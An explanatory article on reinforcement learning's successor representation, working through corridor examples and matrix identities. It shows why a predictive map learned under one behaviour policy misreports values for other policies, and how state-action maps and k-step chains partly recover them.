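# Why a predictive map learned under one behaviour policy misreports other policies

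## What a predictive map records and whose behaviour it assumes

A predictive map is a learned summary, for each situation an agent can be in, of the situations likely to follow. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to act well from the results of its own actions, and neuroscientists have borrowed it to model how animals represent space. Its standard form is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) proposed in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* as a better way of describing states to a learner. A successor representation describes the future under one way of behaving, normally the agent's own behaviour while it was learning. Someone who uses it to predict what follows from a different way of behaving may get predictions for the original behaviour instead, with no sign of the error.

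### States, policies and value

A *state* is a situation the agent can be in, such as a room in a building or a position on a chessboard, and an *action* is something the agent can do there. An action leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. The usual assumption is that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

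A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, including states the agent rarely visits. The *habitual policy*, technically called the behaviour policy, is the one that generated the data a map was learned from. An *alternative policy*, technically called the target policy, is one the agent was not following but that someone wants a prediction about.

*Reward* is a number saying how good it is to be in a state. Later rewards usually count for less, and each step into the future multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. Murphy (2025), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets this as the agent assuming a probability of 1 − γ that everything will stop at the next step.

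The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a particular policy. Value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. A hallway next to a kitchen has a high value for a hungry agent that will walk into the kitchen, but almost none for one that will turn round and leave.

### The successor representation

Dayan started from a question about generalisation: when should a learner treat two states as alike? The answer was that they are alike to the extent that similar states follow them, and so a good description of a state is a list of its likely successors. The successor representation is the table of those lists. It has a row for each starting state and a column for each state that might come later, and the entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π:

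M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s, π ]

The sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the term 1(sₜ = s′) equals 1 if the agent is in s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. Each entry is therefore a discounted count of visits to s′, which can exceed 1 if the agent keeps returning there.

The same table has a compact matrix form. Let P be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy, so that P(s, s′) adds up, over all the actions available in s, the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to s′. The policy gets into the map here, mixed with the facts about the world. The matrix Pᵗ then holds the probabilities of being in each state after t steps, and discounting and adding gives

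M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. (Multiply the series by I − γP and every term cancels except I.)

An agent that has M can compute the value of every state with one multiplication. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several kinds of reward at once, derives this by factoring. If r is the list of rewards, one for each state, then the list of state values is r + γPr + γ²P²r + …. Factoring out r gives (I + γP + γ²P² + …)r, which is M times r. Value therefore splits into M, which describes where the agent will go, and r, which describes what is good there. If the rewards change, the agent can keep M and redo the multiplication, whereas a learner that had stored only the values would have to start collecting experience again. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) points out that one M serves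 for any signal an agent might want to predict, provided the policy and the discount stay the same.

### The two-step corridor

A small example shows how much a predictive map depends on the policy. An agent starts in x0. Going right leads to x1, and going right again leads to the goal room, G. Going left from either x0 or x1 leads home. The episode ends at G or at home, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent usually goes home, choosing right with probability only 0.1 in both x0 and x1.

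In the row for x0, the entry for x0 itself is 1 because the agent starts there. One step later the agent is in x1 with probability 0.1, so the entry for x1 is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Reaching G takes two consecutive right turns, which happens with probability 0.01, and G is two steps away, so its entry is 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.0081. The agent can reach home directly, which contributes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or through x1, which contributes 0.81 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0729, so the entry for home is 0.8829.

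| Row for x0 | x0 | x1 | G | home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: right one time in ten | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.8829 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

Both rows describe the same corridor. If the reward is 1 at G and 0 everywhere else, x0 has a value of 0.0081 under the habit and 0.81 under "always right". This hundredfold difference comes entirely from the agent's behaviour.

Two conventions vary between papers and change these figures, but neither affects the hundredfold gap. The table counts the starting state as a visit, while Murphy starts counting from the next state, which would make the habit's entry for G 0.009. Some papers let a final state lead back to itself forever, which would instead make that entry 0.081. Here the episode ends at G or home, so their rows in P contain only zeros.

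The gap can also produce a wrong decision. Suppose that home gives a reward of 1 and G a reward of 2, and that the agent in x0 uses the habit's map to choose its next step. Home is worth 1 on arrival. The habit's row for x1 has 0.09 for G and 0.81 for home, so x1 is worth 0.18 + 0.81 = 0.99, and the agent chooses home. Yet an agent prepared to go right a second time should value x1 at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations*, a survey of these methods, that when rewards change, the policy ought to change too, and until it does, the values computed from the old map are not quite right. They add that such values are typically still an improvement and a good first guess, which seems fair. If G is worth 10, the habit's map values x1 at 1.71, which is far below the 9 it is worth to an agent that keeps going right, but still above home's 1, so the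 agent chooses correctly.

### How an agent learns the map

An agent seldom knows P. It can learn M anyway by *temporal-difference learning*, which means updating a prediction towards what was just observed plus the discounted prediction at the next state. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write Dayan's version as an update to a whole row at a time. After a move from s to s′, the agent sets

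M(s, :) ← M(s, :) + α [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, :) − M(s, :) ]

Here M(s, :) is the row for s, 1ₛ is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column for s, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the correction that the agent applies at each update. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate of the row and the old one. Part of the new estimate, M(s′, :), is itself a learned prediction. Using the learner's own current predictions as training targets is called *bootstrapping*.

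In the corridor, suppose every row starts with a 1 for its own state and zeros elsewhere, and α is 0.5. In the first episode the agent goes right twice. Its first move raises the entry for x1 in x0's row to 0.45, but the entry for G stays at zero because x1's row has nothing in that column yet. The second move raises the entry for G in x1's row to 0.45. The entry for G in x0's row changes only when the agent next goes from x0 to x1, and it becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.2025. If the agent goes straight home in the following episode, that entry halves. The agent goes straight home in nine episodes out of ten, and the entry settles at 0.0081 if the learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

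The policy does not appear on the right-hand side of the update rule. It only determines how often each s′ occurs, and the table averages over the s′ that occur.

A learner can carry information back along a path either by bootstrapping or by keeping an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states, and updating all of those states at once. Both methods eventually learn the same map. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, fitted a rule that mixes the two to people's reaction times. On a scale from 0 (bootstrapping alone) to 1 (traces alone), their estimates fell between 0.64 and 0.79, so people seem to rely on traces more than most earlier modelling had assumed. A trace-based learner is just as vulnerable to the problem in the corridor, because it also records what followed under the behaviour it saw.

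*Off-policy learning* is the attempt to get round this by learning predictions about one policy from data that another policy generated. (Russek and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for methods that go straight for the values of the best possible policy.)

Some variants of the successor representation handle worlds too large for a table. *Successor features* count features of states, such as the amount of food or light in each, instead of visits to the states, and give the expected discounted sum of those features. The *successor measure* gives the expected discounted time spent in any chosen region of a continuous or very large state space. Other versions specify the first action as well as the starting state. All of these are defined for a particular policy, π.

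### A number without a label

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, omit the policy π from their formulas to keep the notation simple, and they tell the reader so. A learned table also omits π. Its entry in the column for G is 0.0081, and nothing in the table shows that this value assumes an agent that nearly always turns back.

A reader can sometimes work out the policy from the numbers in a predictive map, but only with independent knowledge of what each action does. Suppose a second corridor has a floor so slippery that "right" succeeds one time in ten and otherwise sends the agent sliding home, and the agent there always tries to go right. Its transition matrix P is the same as that of the first agent, which seldom tries to go right in an easy corridor. The two maps are therefore identical, although only the first agent could do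 better by changing its policy.

The effect is just as clear in larger worlds. Carvalho and colleagues compare two maps of one maze from the same starting square. The entry for a square on the shortest path to the goal is 0.16 when the agent wanders at random and 0.66 when it follows the best policy. Entries can also be lower for an agent heading to the goal. In Murphy's account of the same maze, the entry for a square next to the start is 1.0 for that agent and 5.97 for the random wanderer, which keeps drifting back over the square.

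Attali, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete State-Action Abstraction via the Successor Representation*, compared whole rows of the map instead of single entries. They used two rooms of eight squares by eight, joined by one open square, and measured how much each square's row differed from that of a fixed reference square. They did this for a random walk, then for a random walk with an added wall-following routine. Adding wall-following markedly reduced the relative differences between squares. They noted that the map "depends heavily on the given policy", that past work had concentrated on random walks, and that the map's usefulness under more general policies remained an open problem.

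Something similar may happen in brains. Stachenfeld and colleagues modelled place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, as columns of a successor representation. When the simulated agent moved along a track in one direction more often than the other, the region where each model cell fired stretched backwards, against the usual direction of travel. Experimenters have recorded the same skew in animals. If the model is right, where these cells fire depends on the animal's habits as well as on the track.

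### Accurate and faithful

A *decoded expectation* is a prediction about the future that an observer reads out of an agent's learned map or internal activity. It is *accurate* if it matches the world and *faithful* if it matches what the agent itself predicts. Observers need to keep these two standards separate.

Accuracy about the world and faithfulness to the map can each occur without the other. If an observer reads 0.0081 from the finished corridor map and gives it as a forecast of the agent's usual behaviour, the forecast is both accurate and faithful. If the observer gives the same number as a forecast of what would happen if the agent always went right, it is still faithful to the map but too low by a factor of a hundred. Another observer might calculate 0.81 from the floor plan and say that the agent expects this. That figure is accurate for "always right" but unfaithful, because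 nothing in the agent's map corresponds to it. Early in learning, when the entry was 0.2025, a faithful reading would have been inaccurate even for the agent's usual behaviour.

People's expectations show a gap of this sort too. In the experiment that Kahn and colleagues analysed, participants responded to 1,500 stimuli whose order came from a random walk on a hidden network, and a quick response suggested that the participant had expected the stimulus. The researchers compared a successor map learned trial by trial with the true map of the network, and the learned map fitted the reaction times better on all three kinds of network. However, a simpler model that tracked only how recently and how often each stimulus had appeared fitted better than the learned map when each was used alone. When the researchers added that recency effect to both maps, the learned map still fitted significantly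 better than the true one on two of the networks, but not on the third, where the stimuli formed tight clusters.

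## What the algebra says when the policy changes

In the corridor, the entry for G is 0.0081 in the habit's map and 0.81 in the map for "always right". Murphy counts this dependence on policy as one of the successor representation's two key limits, along with its need for a finite list of states. A few lines of matrix algebra give the exact error for any pair of policies and show which states it comes from. They also show that the agent cannot answer some questions about an alternative policy from the map, however well it has learned the map.

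### The difference between two maps

Let P and M be the transition matrix and the map for the habitual policy, and P′ and M′ those for the alternative. Both policies operate in the same world, so P and P′ differ only because the policies choose differently. The inverse of M is I − γP and the inverse of M′ is I − γP′. Subtracting one from the other gives

M⁻¹ − M′⁻¹ = γ(P′ − P)

Now multiply both sides by M′ on the left and by M on the right. The left-hand side becomes M′ − M, so

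M′ − M = γM′(P′ − P)M

This identity is exact, however far apart the two policies are. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses it to prove a bound on how much a policy update can change an agent's performance.

For one starting state and one destination, the identity gives the error in the map's entry as a sum over all states. Each state contributes the alternative policy's discounted visits to it, times γ, times the change in expected visits to the destination if the agent took one step there under the alternative policy and then returned to its habitual one. The error therefore comes from states that the alternative policy visits and where it acts differently from the habitual policy. The different action must also change the expected visits to the destination. If two doors lead into the same room, policies that differ only in which door they prefer have the same map.

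In the corridor, switching to "always right" moves 0.9 of the probability from home to the next room along, in both x0 and x1. The agent starts in x0, which counts as one visit. The next room is x1, where the habit's entry for G is 0.09, so the change in x0 contributes 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.0729. Under "always right", discounted visits to x1 come to 0.9. The next room is G itself, where the entry is 1, so the change in x1 contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729. The sum is 0.8019, which equals 0.81 − 0.0081.

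How the total divides between the two rooms depends on the order of the maps in the identity. The identity also holds with the maps swapped, M′ − M = γM(P′ − P)M′, which is the form *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses. In that order, x0 contributes 0.729 and x1 contributes 0.0729. Reaching G takes both turns, so there is no fact about how much of the error belongs to each.

### How large the error can be

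The identity also gives a worst case. Measure the difference between two rows by adding up the absolute differences between their entries. The rows of P add up to at most 1, so the rows of M add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and the same goes for M′. Putting these limits into the identity gives

largest row difference between M and M′ ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × largest row difference between P and P′

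One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from M′ and reflects how many chances the alternative policy has to act differently. The other comes from M and reflects how long the effects of each different action last. The multiplier is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99.

The same square appears in the *simulation lemma*, a standard result about the error in values an agent computes from an imperfect model of the world. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this error as growing with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

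These multipliers overstate the danger. Two maps with the same discount factor can differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) in any row, because the discounted visits in each row have a fixed total. Once P and P′ differ by more than 2(1 − γ), the bound from these multipliers exceeds that maximum and so adds no information.

| γ | Multiplier in the bound | Largest possible difference between map rows | Difference between P and P′ beyond which the bound is useless |
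|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 18 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 198 | 0.02 |

In the corridor, the largest row difference between P and P′ is 1.8, so the bound is 162. The actual difference between the two rows for x0 is about 2.49.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain where the slack comes from. The usual proof lets the two processes drift apart by the same amount of probability at every step, until they have misplaced more probability than there is. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. If ε is the largest row difference between the transition matrices, at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both cases, the gap in value is then at most

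1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

This result is stated for one policy in two different worlds, but the proof depends only on the two transition matrices, so it also applies to two policies in one world.

They also show that no smaller bound is possible, using a two-state example that can be restated in terms of policies. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and its usual policy is to stay there. Under the alternative policy, it leaves one time in ten, through a door that locks behind it, for a room with no reward. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and the alternative is worth about 9.2. The true gap is therefore about 91, while the older bound allows a gap of 990, which is uninformative because no value can exceed 100. Over a long horizon, a policy that differs from the usual one in one choice out of ten can lose nearly all the value predicted by the map learned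 under the usual policy.

### When the error is small

A shorter horizon reduces the absolute difference between the two maps. At γ = 0 they are identical, since each records only the starting state. At γ = 0.5 the corridor's entries for G fall to 0.0025 and 0.25, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.8019 to 0.2475. The second entry is still a hundred times the first, so the shorter horizon doesn't help an observer who cares about ratios.

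Similar policies have similar maps, but "similar" is a demanding condition when γ is close to 1. Substituting the identity into itself repeatedly gives a series of corrections to the old map:

M′ = M + γM(P′ − P)M + γ²M(P′ − P)M(P′ − P)M + …

The series is sure to converge if the largest row difference is below (1 − γ)/γ. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020), which builds a training method on a similar expansion, uses the same threshold in its guarantees. The threshold corresponds to changing about one choice in 18 at γ = 0.9 and about one in 200 at γ = 0.99.

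The first correction amounts to changing one decision at a time and leaving the others to habit. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give a theorem of this type: the rate at which an agent's visits start to change, as its policy starts to change, can be calculated from the current policy's map, provided that the map is indexed by actions as well as states. So an old map does carry some information about nearby policies. "Always right" is not nearby. The first correction adds 0.0729 for changing the turn at x0 alone and 0.0729 for changing the turn at x1 alone, which brings the estimate for G up to only 0.1539. The remaining 0.6561 comes from the second correction, which changes both turns together. (The series stops there, because the agent never makes more than two choices.)

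The error is also small if the policies differ only in states that the alternative policy rarely reaches. Suppose the alternative agent keeps the habit at x0 but always goes right at x1. It gets to x1 only one time in ten, and its entry for G in the row for x0 is 0.081, 0.0729 more than the habit's. In the row for x1, however, the entry rises from 0.09 to 0.9, so the habit's map can be badly wrong for an agent already halfway down the corridor even when it is nearly right for one at the entrance.

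When the differences are confined in this way, an observer can often tell from the old policy's data that the error will be small, because the two policies behave identically until the agent first reaches a state where they differ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* gives a bound based on this, which uses the average difference between the policies over the states the old policy visits instead of the largest difference at any state. For the x0 row and the switch to "always right", this lowers the bound from 162 to 17.7, just under the ceiling of 18.

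### Effects that the map leaves out

All of these calculations use P′, and an observer who has only the habit's map may not be able to derive P′ from it.

Suppose the agent's habit changes slightly, so that it still goes right one time in ten at x0 but never at x1. Consider two worlds that differ only in whether going right at x1 leads to G or to a pit. Both worlds contain G and the pit, and the episode ends on reaching either. Because the agent never goes right at x1, the x1 row of the transition matrix P gives home probability 1 in both worlds. The other rows also match, so the two worlds have the same P. They therefore have the same M, which is calculated from P and γ alone.

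Any calculation that starts from M must then give the same answer in both worlds. But the correct entry for G under "always right" is 0.81 in the first world and 0 in the second, so any single answer is off by at least 0.405 in one of them. More experience under the original policy cannot help, because the error remains even when the agent has learned M perfectly.

It might seem that the agent only needs to try every action now and then. That isn't enough either, if all it keeps is a map from states to states. Rearranging M = (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

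P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ

so an observer can recover the habit's whole transition matrix from its map. Each row of P, though, averages over the actions, and the average does not determine the parts.

The original habit goes right at x1 one time in ten, and the recovered row for x1 gives G a probability of 0.1 and home 0.9. In the corridor as described, right leads to G and left leads home. But the row would be the same if right always led home and left led to G one time in nine, since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. In that second world, "always right" never reaches G. An observer therefore cannot tell from the row what each action does, even if they know the policy exactly. In the slippery corridor, the observer could not separate the policy from the world, but there the policy was unknown.

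Knowledge from outside the map can settle the matter. If the observer knows that moves in this corridor are deterministic, only "right" can account for a probability of 0.1. A map that records the first action separately also helps, but only for actions the agent has tried.

Once an agent has P′ from some such source, it can repair the map with little computation. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, considered a barrier that appears in a familiar maze. They showed that the correction to a stored map is a matrix whose rank equals the number of states whose transitions have changed, so an agent can compute the correction from the old map without starting again. The same algebra covers a change of policy, and in the corridor the correction has rank two. Piray and Daw add that correcting the successor representation for the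 barrier would not be enough on its own for replanning, because the old policy will not suit the new maze.

An agent could instead store a one-step model that represents each action separately, and compute a map for any policy when it needs one. Its predictions would still depend somewhat on its behaviour policy. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, for models whose accuracy is measured on their training data. In this version, the error in a policy's value has two parts, one from the model's inaccuracy and one from the divergence between that policy and the policy that collected the data.

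### When the reward changes

Reward does not appear in P or M, so M remains a correct map of the old policy when the reward changes. But the old policy may no longer be the right one to use, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that M alone does not straightforwardly determine how the best policy changes.

Multiplying the identity by the new rewards shows what an agent can still get from the old map. If V and V′ are the values of the two policies under those rewards, then

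V′ − V = γM′(P′ − P)V

Suppose that in every state the alternative policy picks the action whose next state has the highest old value. Then no entry of (P′ − P)V or M′ is negative, so V′ is at least as high as V in every state. This guarantee, which Russek and colleagues also note, is why old maps make decent first guesses.

The improvement can be tiny. With a reward of 1 at home and 2 at G, as before, an agent using the habit's map goes straight home from x0, though it would go right from x1. This new policy is worth 0.9 from x0, against 0.8991 for the habit and 1.62 for going right twice. A second round would fix the mistake, because x1 is worth 1.8 under the new policy and the agent should head for it. Piray and Daw describe this alternation between updating the policy and re-solving for the map as the classic policy iteration algorithm. It works if the agent can recompute its map from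 knowledge of what the actions do. An agent that learns only from experience can't correct the mistake, because it now goes home every time, never visits x1 and never updates the row that caused the mistake.

Piray and Daw trace the difficulty to how choices depend on one another. The value of turning left now depends on which way the agent will turn at the next junction, and a stored map is built on the turn the old policy would make there. They conclude that the map is useful for replanning only when the new policy is similar to the old one. They propose changing the problem by penalizing the agent for departing from a default policy. A single map, computed under the default, then yields the best policy for any goal. In a simulated 10-by-10 maze, it gave the shortest path between every pair of squares.

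That convenience depends on the agent being able to choose its next state. Piray and Daw extend the method to worlds with some randomness, but they report a case where it fails. One action leads to an even gamble between +10 and −10, and the other leads to something better on average. The method chooses the gamble because it computes the best route as if the agent controlled every transition, including the gamble's outcome.

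A change of goal can alter much of the map at once. In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) trained simulated agents to reach a goal in a building of four connected rooms, 10 steps from the start, and then moved the goal to a place 18 steps from the start. The building stayed the same, but the successor representation, which the agents kept learning throughout, changed drastically to fit the new best policy. Agents that used its rows to describe each state performed markedly worse when the goal moved, although they still adapted more efficiently than agents with no predictive description.

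Yu and Lengyel also built a map over multi-step routines, such as crossing a room to a doorway, instead of single moves. That map changed significantly less between the two goals, and agents using it adapted faster. The identity suggests that this is because two policies that differ in many single steps may still lead through the same doorway, so fewer differences add up in the map. Such a map depends less on the policy, but it still depends on how the agent chooses among routines.

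## Maps over states and actions: one changed action is not a changed policy

The habit's map averages over the agent's possible first actions, so an observer cannot tell from it where "right" leads. A *state-action successor map* solves this by keeping a separate row for each first action. Its entry M(s, a, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and then follows its policy π. *Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) traces the definition to White (1996). Multiplying each entry in a row by the reward at s′ and summing the results gives the value of taking a in s, usually written Q(s, a).

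The map satisfies a recursion:

M(s, a, ·) = 1ₛ + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) M(s′, a′, ·)

The sum runs over next states s′ and next actions a′. It does not include the probability of the first action, because the agent takes that action for certain. The policy enters at the next step, through π(a′ | s′). To handle this term, a simulated agent in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* averages the next state's rows over the actions it might take there, whereas the model in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* uses the row for the action actually taken next. In both, the agent's own policy determines every action after the first.

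Here are the corridor's rows for each first action, alongside the earlier ones for the habit and "always right":

| Starting from x0 | x1 | G | home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit throughout | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.8829 |
| Right once, then habit | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| Left once | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Always right | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The state-action map contains the second and third rows but not the fourth. Its entry for G after "right" is 0.081 because the forced move takes the agent to x1, where it turns back nine times in ten under the habit.

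### Two meanings of "what if it went right?"

A map over states and actions can predict what would happen if the agent went right once, but not what would happen if it went right from now on. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2026) defines a map in which the experimenter sets only the first action and a fixed policy chooses the rest, and calls the result "reward-independent but policy-dependent".

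The second half of that description is easy to overlook. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) use a state-action map to build agents that can adapt quickly when the costs of visiting places change. Their formula includes the policy, but in words they describe the entry as how often the agent reaches s′ when it chooses a in s, without mentioning what it does afterwards. The omission doesn't affect their method, which uses the map to compare actions, but anyone who took the words literally would underestimate G in the corridor by a factor of ten.

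The error grows tenfold with each extra turn. In a corridor where G is n right turns away, the entry for G is γⁿ × 0.1ⁿ under the habit, γⁿ × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹ after one forced "right", and γⁿ under "always right". The entry after one forced "right" is therefore too low for "always right" by a factor of 10ⁿ⁻¹, whatever the discount. With five turns, it is 0.000059, while the correct value for "always right" is 0.59. An observer who compares the forced row with the habit's row sees a tenfold increase at any corridor length and might conclude that changing the policy would also raise the entry tenfold, when at five turns it would raise it 100,000-fold.

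This confusion causes a larger error when the action is rarer under the habit. If the habit already goes right nine times in ten, the one-action figure at five turns is too low by a factor of only about 1.5.

Explanations of why an agent preferred one action to another often subtract one row of the map from another. The difference describes a single deviation, not a changed policy. The comparison of action values in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, assumes the same policy after both actions. An agent that chooses among several stored policies has the same limitation in each of its maps, since each map assumes the agent follows one particular policy after the first action.

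### Good enough for choosing

The one-action figure can be wrong by orders of magnitude, but much of reinforcement learning relies on it because of the *policy improvement theorem*. This theorem is the general form of the guarantee that makes old maps decent first guesses. Suppose that in every state, taking the new policy's action once and then returning to the habit is worth at least as much as following the habit. Then following the new policy all the time is also worth at least as much as following the habit, from every state.

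The proof adds steps of the new policy one at a time. By assumption, taking one step of the new policy and then returning to the old one is no worse than following the old policy throughout. The same assumption applies in whatever state the agent reaches next, so taking two new steps before returning is no worse than taking one. Likewise, three steps are no worse than two, and so on. In the limit, following the new policy forever is no worse than following the old one.

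This argument also shows how the one-action value misleads. It is the first step in a sequence of values that never decreases, so for a policy that meets the theorem's condition, it is a lower bound on that policy's value. With a reward of 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, the values from x0 rise from 0.0081 to 0.081 to 0.81. An agent that compares 0.081 for "right" with 0 for "left" chooses correctly, but if it treated 0.081 as a forecast of its future reward, the forecast would be ten times too low.

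When a change of policy makes things worse, the value of changing one action is too high rather than too low. Suppose G is replaced by a pit worth −10, and home is worth 1. From x0, the habit is worth 0.80, one "right" followed by the habit is worth −0.081, and "always right" is worth −8.1. If a safety check used −0.081 as the value of always going right, the harm would look almost negligible. The agent would still avoid the pit, since "left" is worth 0.9.

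Chen and colleagues measured how well a model chooses actions in this limited sense. From each starting state in a physics simulator, they ran one copy of the simulation for each candidate first action. Each copy ran for 12 steps in total, and all copies shared the same random later actions and the same noise. They trained the model on the differences between the copies. On a simulated reaching task, it picked the best first action for rewards not used in training 95.5% of the time, against 20% by chance. "Best" here assumes an agent that acts at random afterwards, and Chen and colleagues warn that the score is not evidence that an agent using the model would succeed at the task.

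There is better evidence that one round of improvement can help a lot in practice. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) used fixed recordings of simulated robots to estimate the action values of the policy that made the recordings. They then improved that policy once, keeping it close to the recorded behaviour, and stopped. This usually beat the best results then reported for methods that repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy. In their own like-for-like comparison on one set of hopping-robot data, it scored 83.3 against 54.2 for the repeated method. They attribute the repeated method's weaker results to its need to evaluate policies that did not produce the data, which lets errors build up from round to round.

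The exception was recordings of random behaviour. On those for a running robot, one round of improvement scored 6.9 and repeated improvement scored 16.3. They suggest that repeated improvement does better when the data are plentiful and cover many actions, and that one round is often preferable when the recorded policy is already fairly good but narrow. All of these scores come from running the new policy, so they show that the recorded policy's values were useful for choosing the new one, but not that those values predicted how well it would do.

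One round is not guaranteed in general to find the best behaviour. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) points this out about its own single-step method. The corridor with 1 at home and 2 at G is a counterexample, because one round sends the agent straight home.

### Following the alternative for k steps

The ladder in the proof is also a way of computing the full answer. Start with the habit's map, M₀ = M, and define

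Mₖ = I + γP′Mₖ₋₁

where P′ is the alternative policy's transition matrix. Then Mₖ is the map for an agent that follows the alternative for k steps and the habit from then on. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2022), in *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning*, call this behaviour a k-step expedition and build a learning method on the corresponding chain of values.

In the corridor, the entry for G goes from 0.0081 to 0.081 to 0.81, reaching its final value with the second link. In the n-step corridor, each link recovers one factor of ten. The two increases, 0.0729 and 0.729, match those that the exact identity M′ − M = γM′(P′ − P)M assigned to x0 and x1. They match because adding up the increases over an endless chain gives the identity.

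The remaining error also has an exact form, which for a table is

Mₖ − M′ = (γP′)ᵏ(M − M′)

The error left after k links is γᵏ times the error of the habit's map at wherever the alternative policy has taken the agent after k steps. To guarantee that the largest error in the map's rows shrinks to a hundredth of its size, an observer needs 44 links at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

One of the test worlds that Schmitt and colleagues used has three states in a row. Going right always gives a reward of 1 and going left always gives −1, even when a wall stops the agent from moving. The behaviour policy chooses left or right with equal probability, and the alternative policy always goes right. At γ = 0.99, the behaviour policy is worth 0, going right once and then following the behaviour policy is worth 1, and always going right is worth 100. An exact chain would have reached 92.4 after 256 links.

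The learners had 100,000 steps of coin-flip experience. When the learner trained one link at a time, with at least 500 links in the run, its typical error was 0.2. When it trained up to 256 links at once, the error was 77.9. An exact chain of 256 links would have been off by only 7.6, so slow learning must account for most of that error. At γ = 0.9, both versions were accurate to within 0.1. The chain is a sound idea, but learning it over long horizons can take a great deal of experience.

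Computing each link requires an estimate of where the alternative policy's actions lead, which the learner gets by reweighting transitions in which the agent happened to take those actions. Schmitt and colleagues prove that the expected updates still converge when values depend on learned features instead of a table, whereas those of ordinary off-policy learning may not. The updates can converge to a wrong answer, but in randomly generated environments the chain could nearly always get as close as desired to the answer ordinary off-policy learning aims for.

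### The model inside the map

A defender of the state-action map can object that if the table is exact and the agent has tried every action, the map already contains everything needed to predict any policy. On this view, the complaint should be about readers who stop at 0.081.

The objection is correct. Write M for the habit's ordinary state-to-state map, which is the average of the state-action rows weighted by the habit's choices. The recursion then becomes M(s, a, ·) = 1ₛ + γP(· | s, a)M. Subtract 1ₛ, multiply on the right by M⁻¹ and divide by γ:

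P(· | s, a) = (M(s, a, ·) − 1ₛ)M⁻¹ / γ

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula in matrix form and note that, for a given policy, one-step models and state-action maps correspond one to one. Subtracting 1ₛ removes the visit to the starting state, and multiplying by M⁻¹ removes all visits made under the behaviour policy after the next state.

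For "right" at x0, the row without the starting visit is 0.9 for x1, 0.081 for G and 0.729 for home. The x1 row of the inverse of the habit's map is 1 for x1, −0.09 for G and −0.81 for home. Multiplying the "right" row by this inverse gives 0.9 for x1, 0.081 − 0.081 = 0 for G and 0.729 − 0.729 = 0 for home. Dividing by 0.9 shows that "right" at x0 leads to x1 with certainty. The same steps show that "right" at x1 leads to G. An observer can then write down P′ for "always right" and compute M′ = (I − γP′)⁻¹, whose entry for G is 0.81.

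An agent that stores an exact state-action table still has the information it needs to simulate trajectories, though simulating them is less convenient. This qualifies the common remark, made by Carvalho and colleagues among others, that an agent gives up the ability to simulate trajectories when it stores a successor representation.

The calculation requires M, so the observer has to know the habit or have the state map as well. A larger table removes that requirement. The drinking study's model has a column for each later state *and action*, so inverting its map would give the probability of each next state multiplied by the habit's probability of each action there. Adding these products over the actions gives the one-step model, and dividing them by that sum gives the habit. Such a map therefore contains the policy it was learned under, although a reader has to invert a matrix to find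 it.

### Where the recovery breaks down

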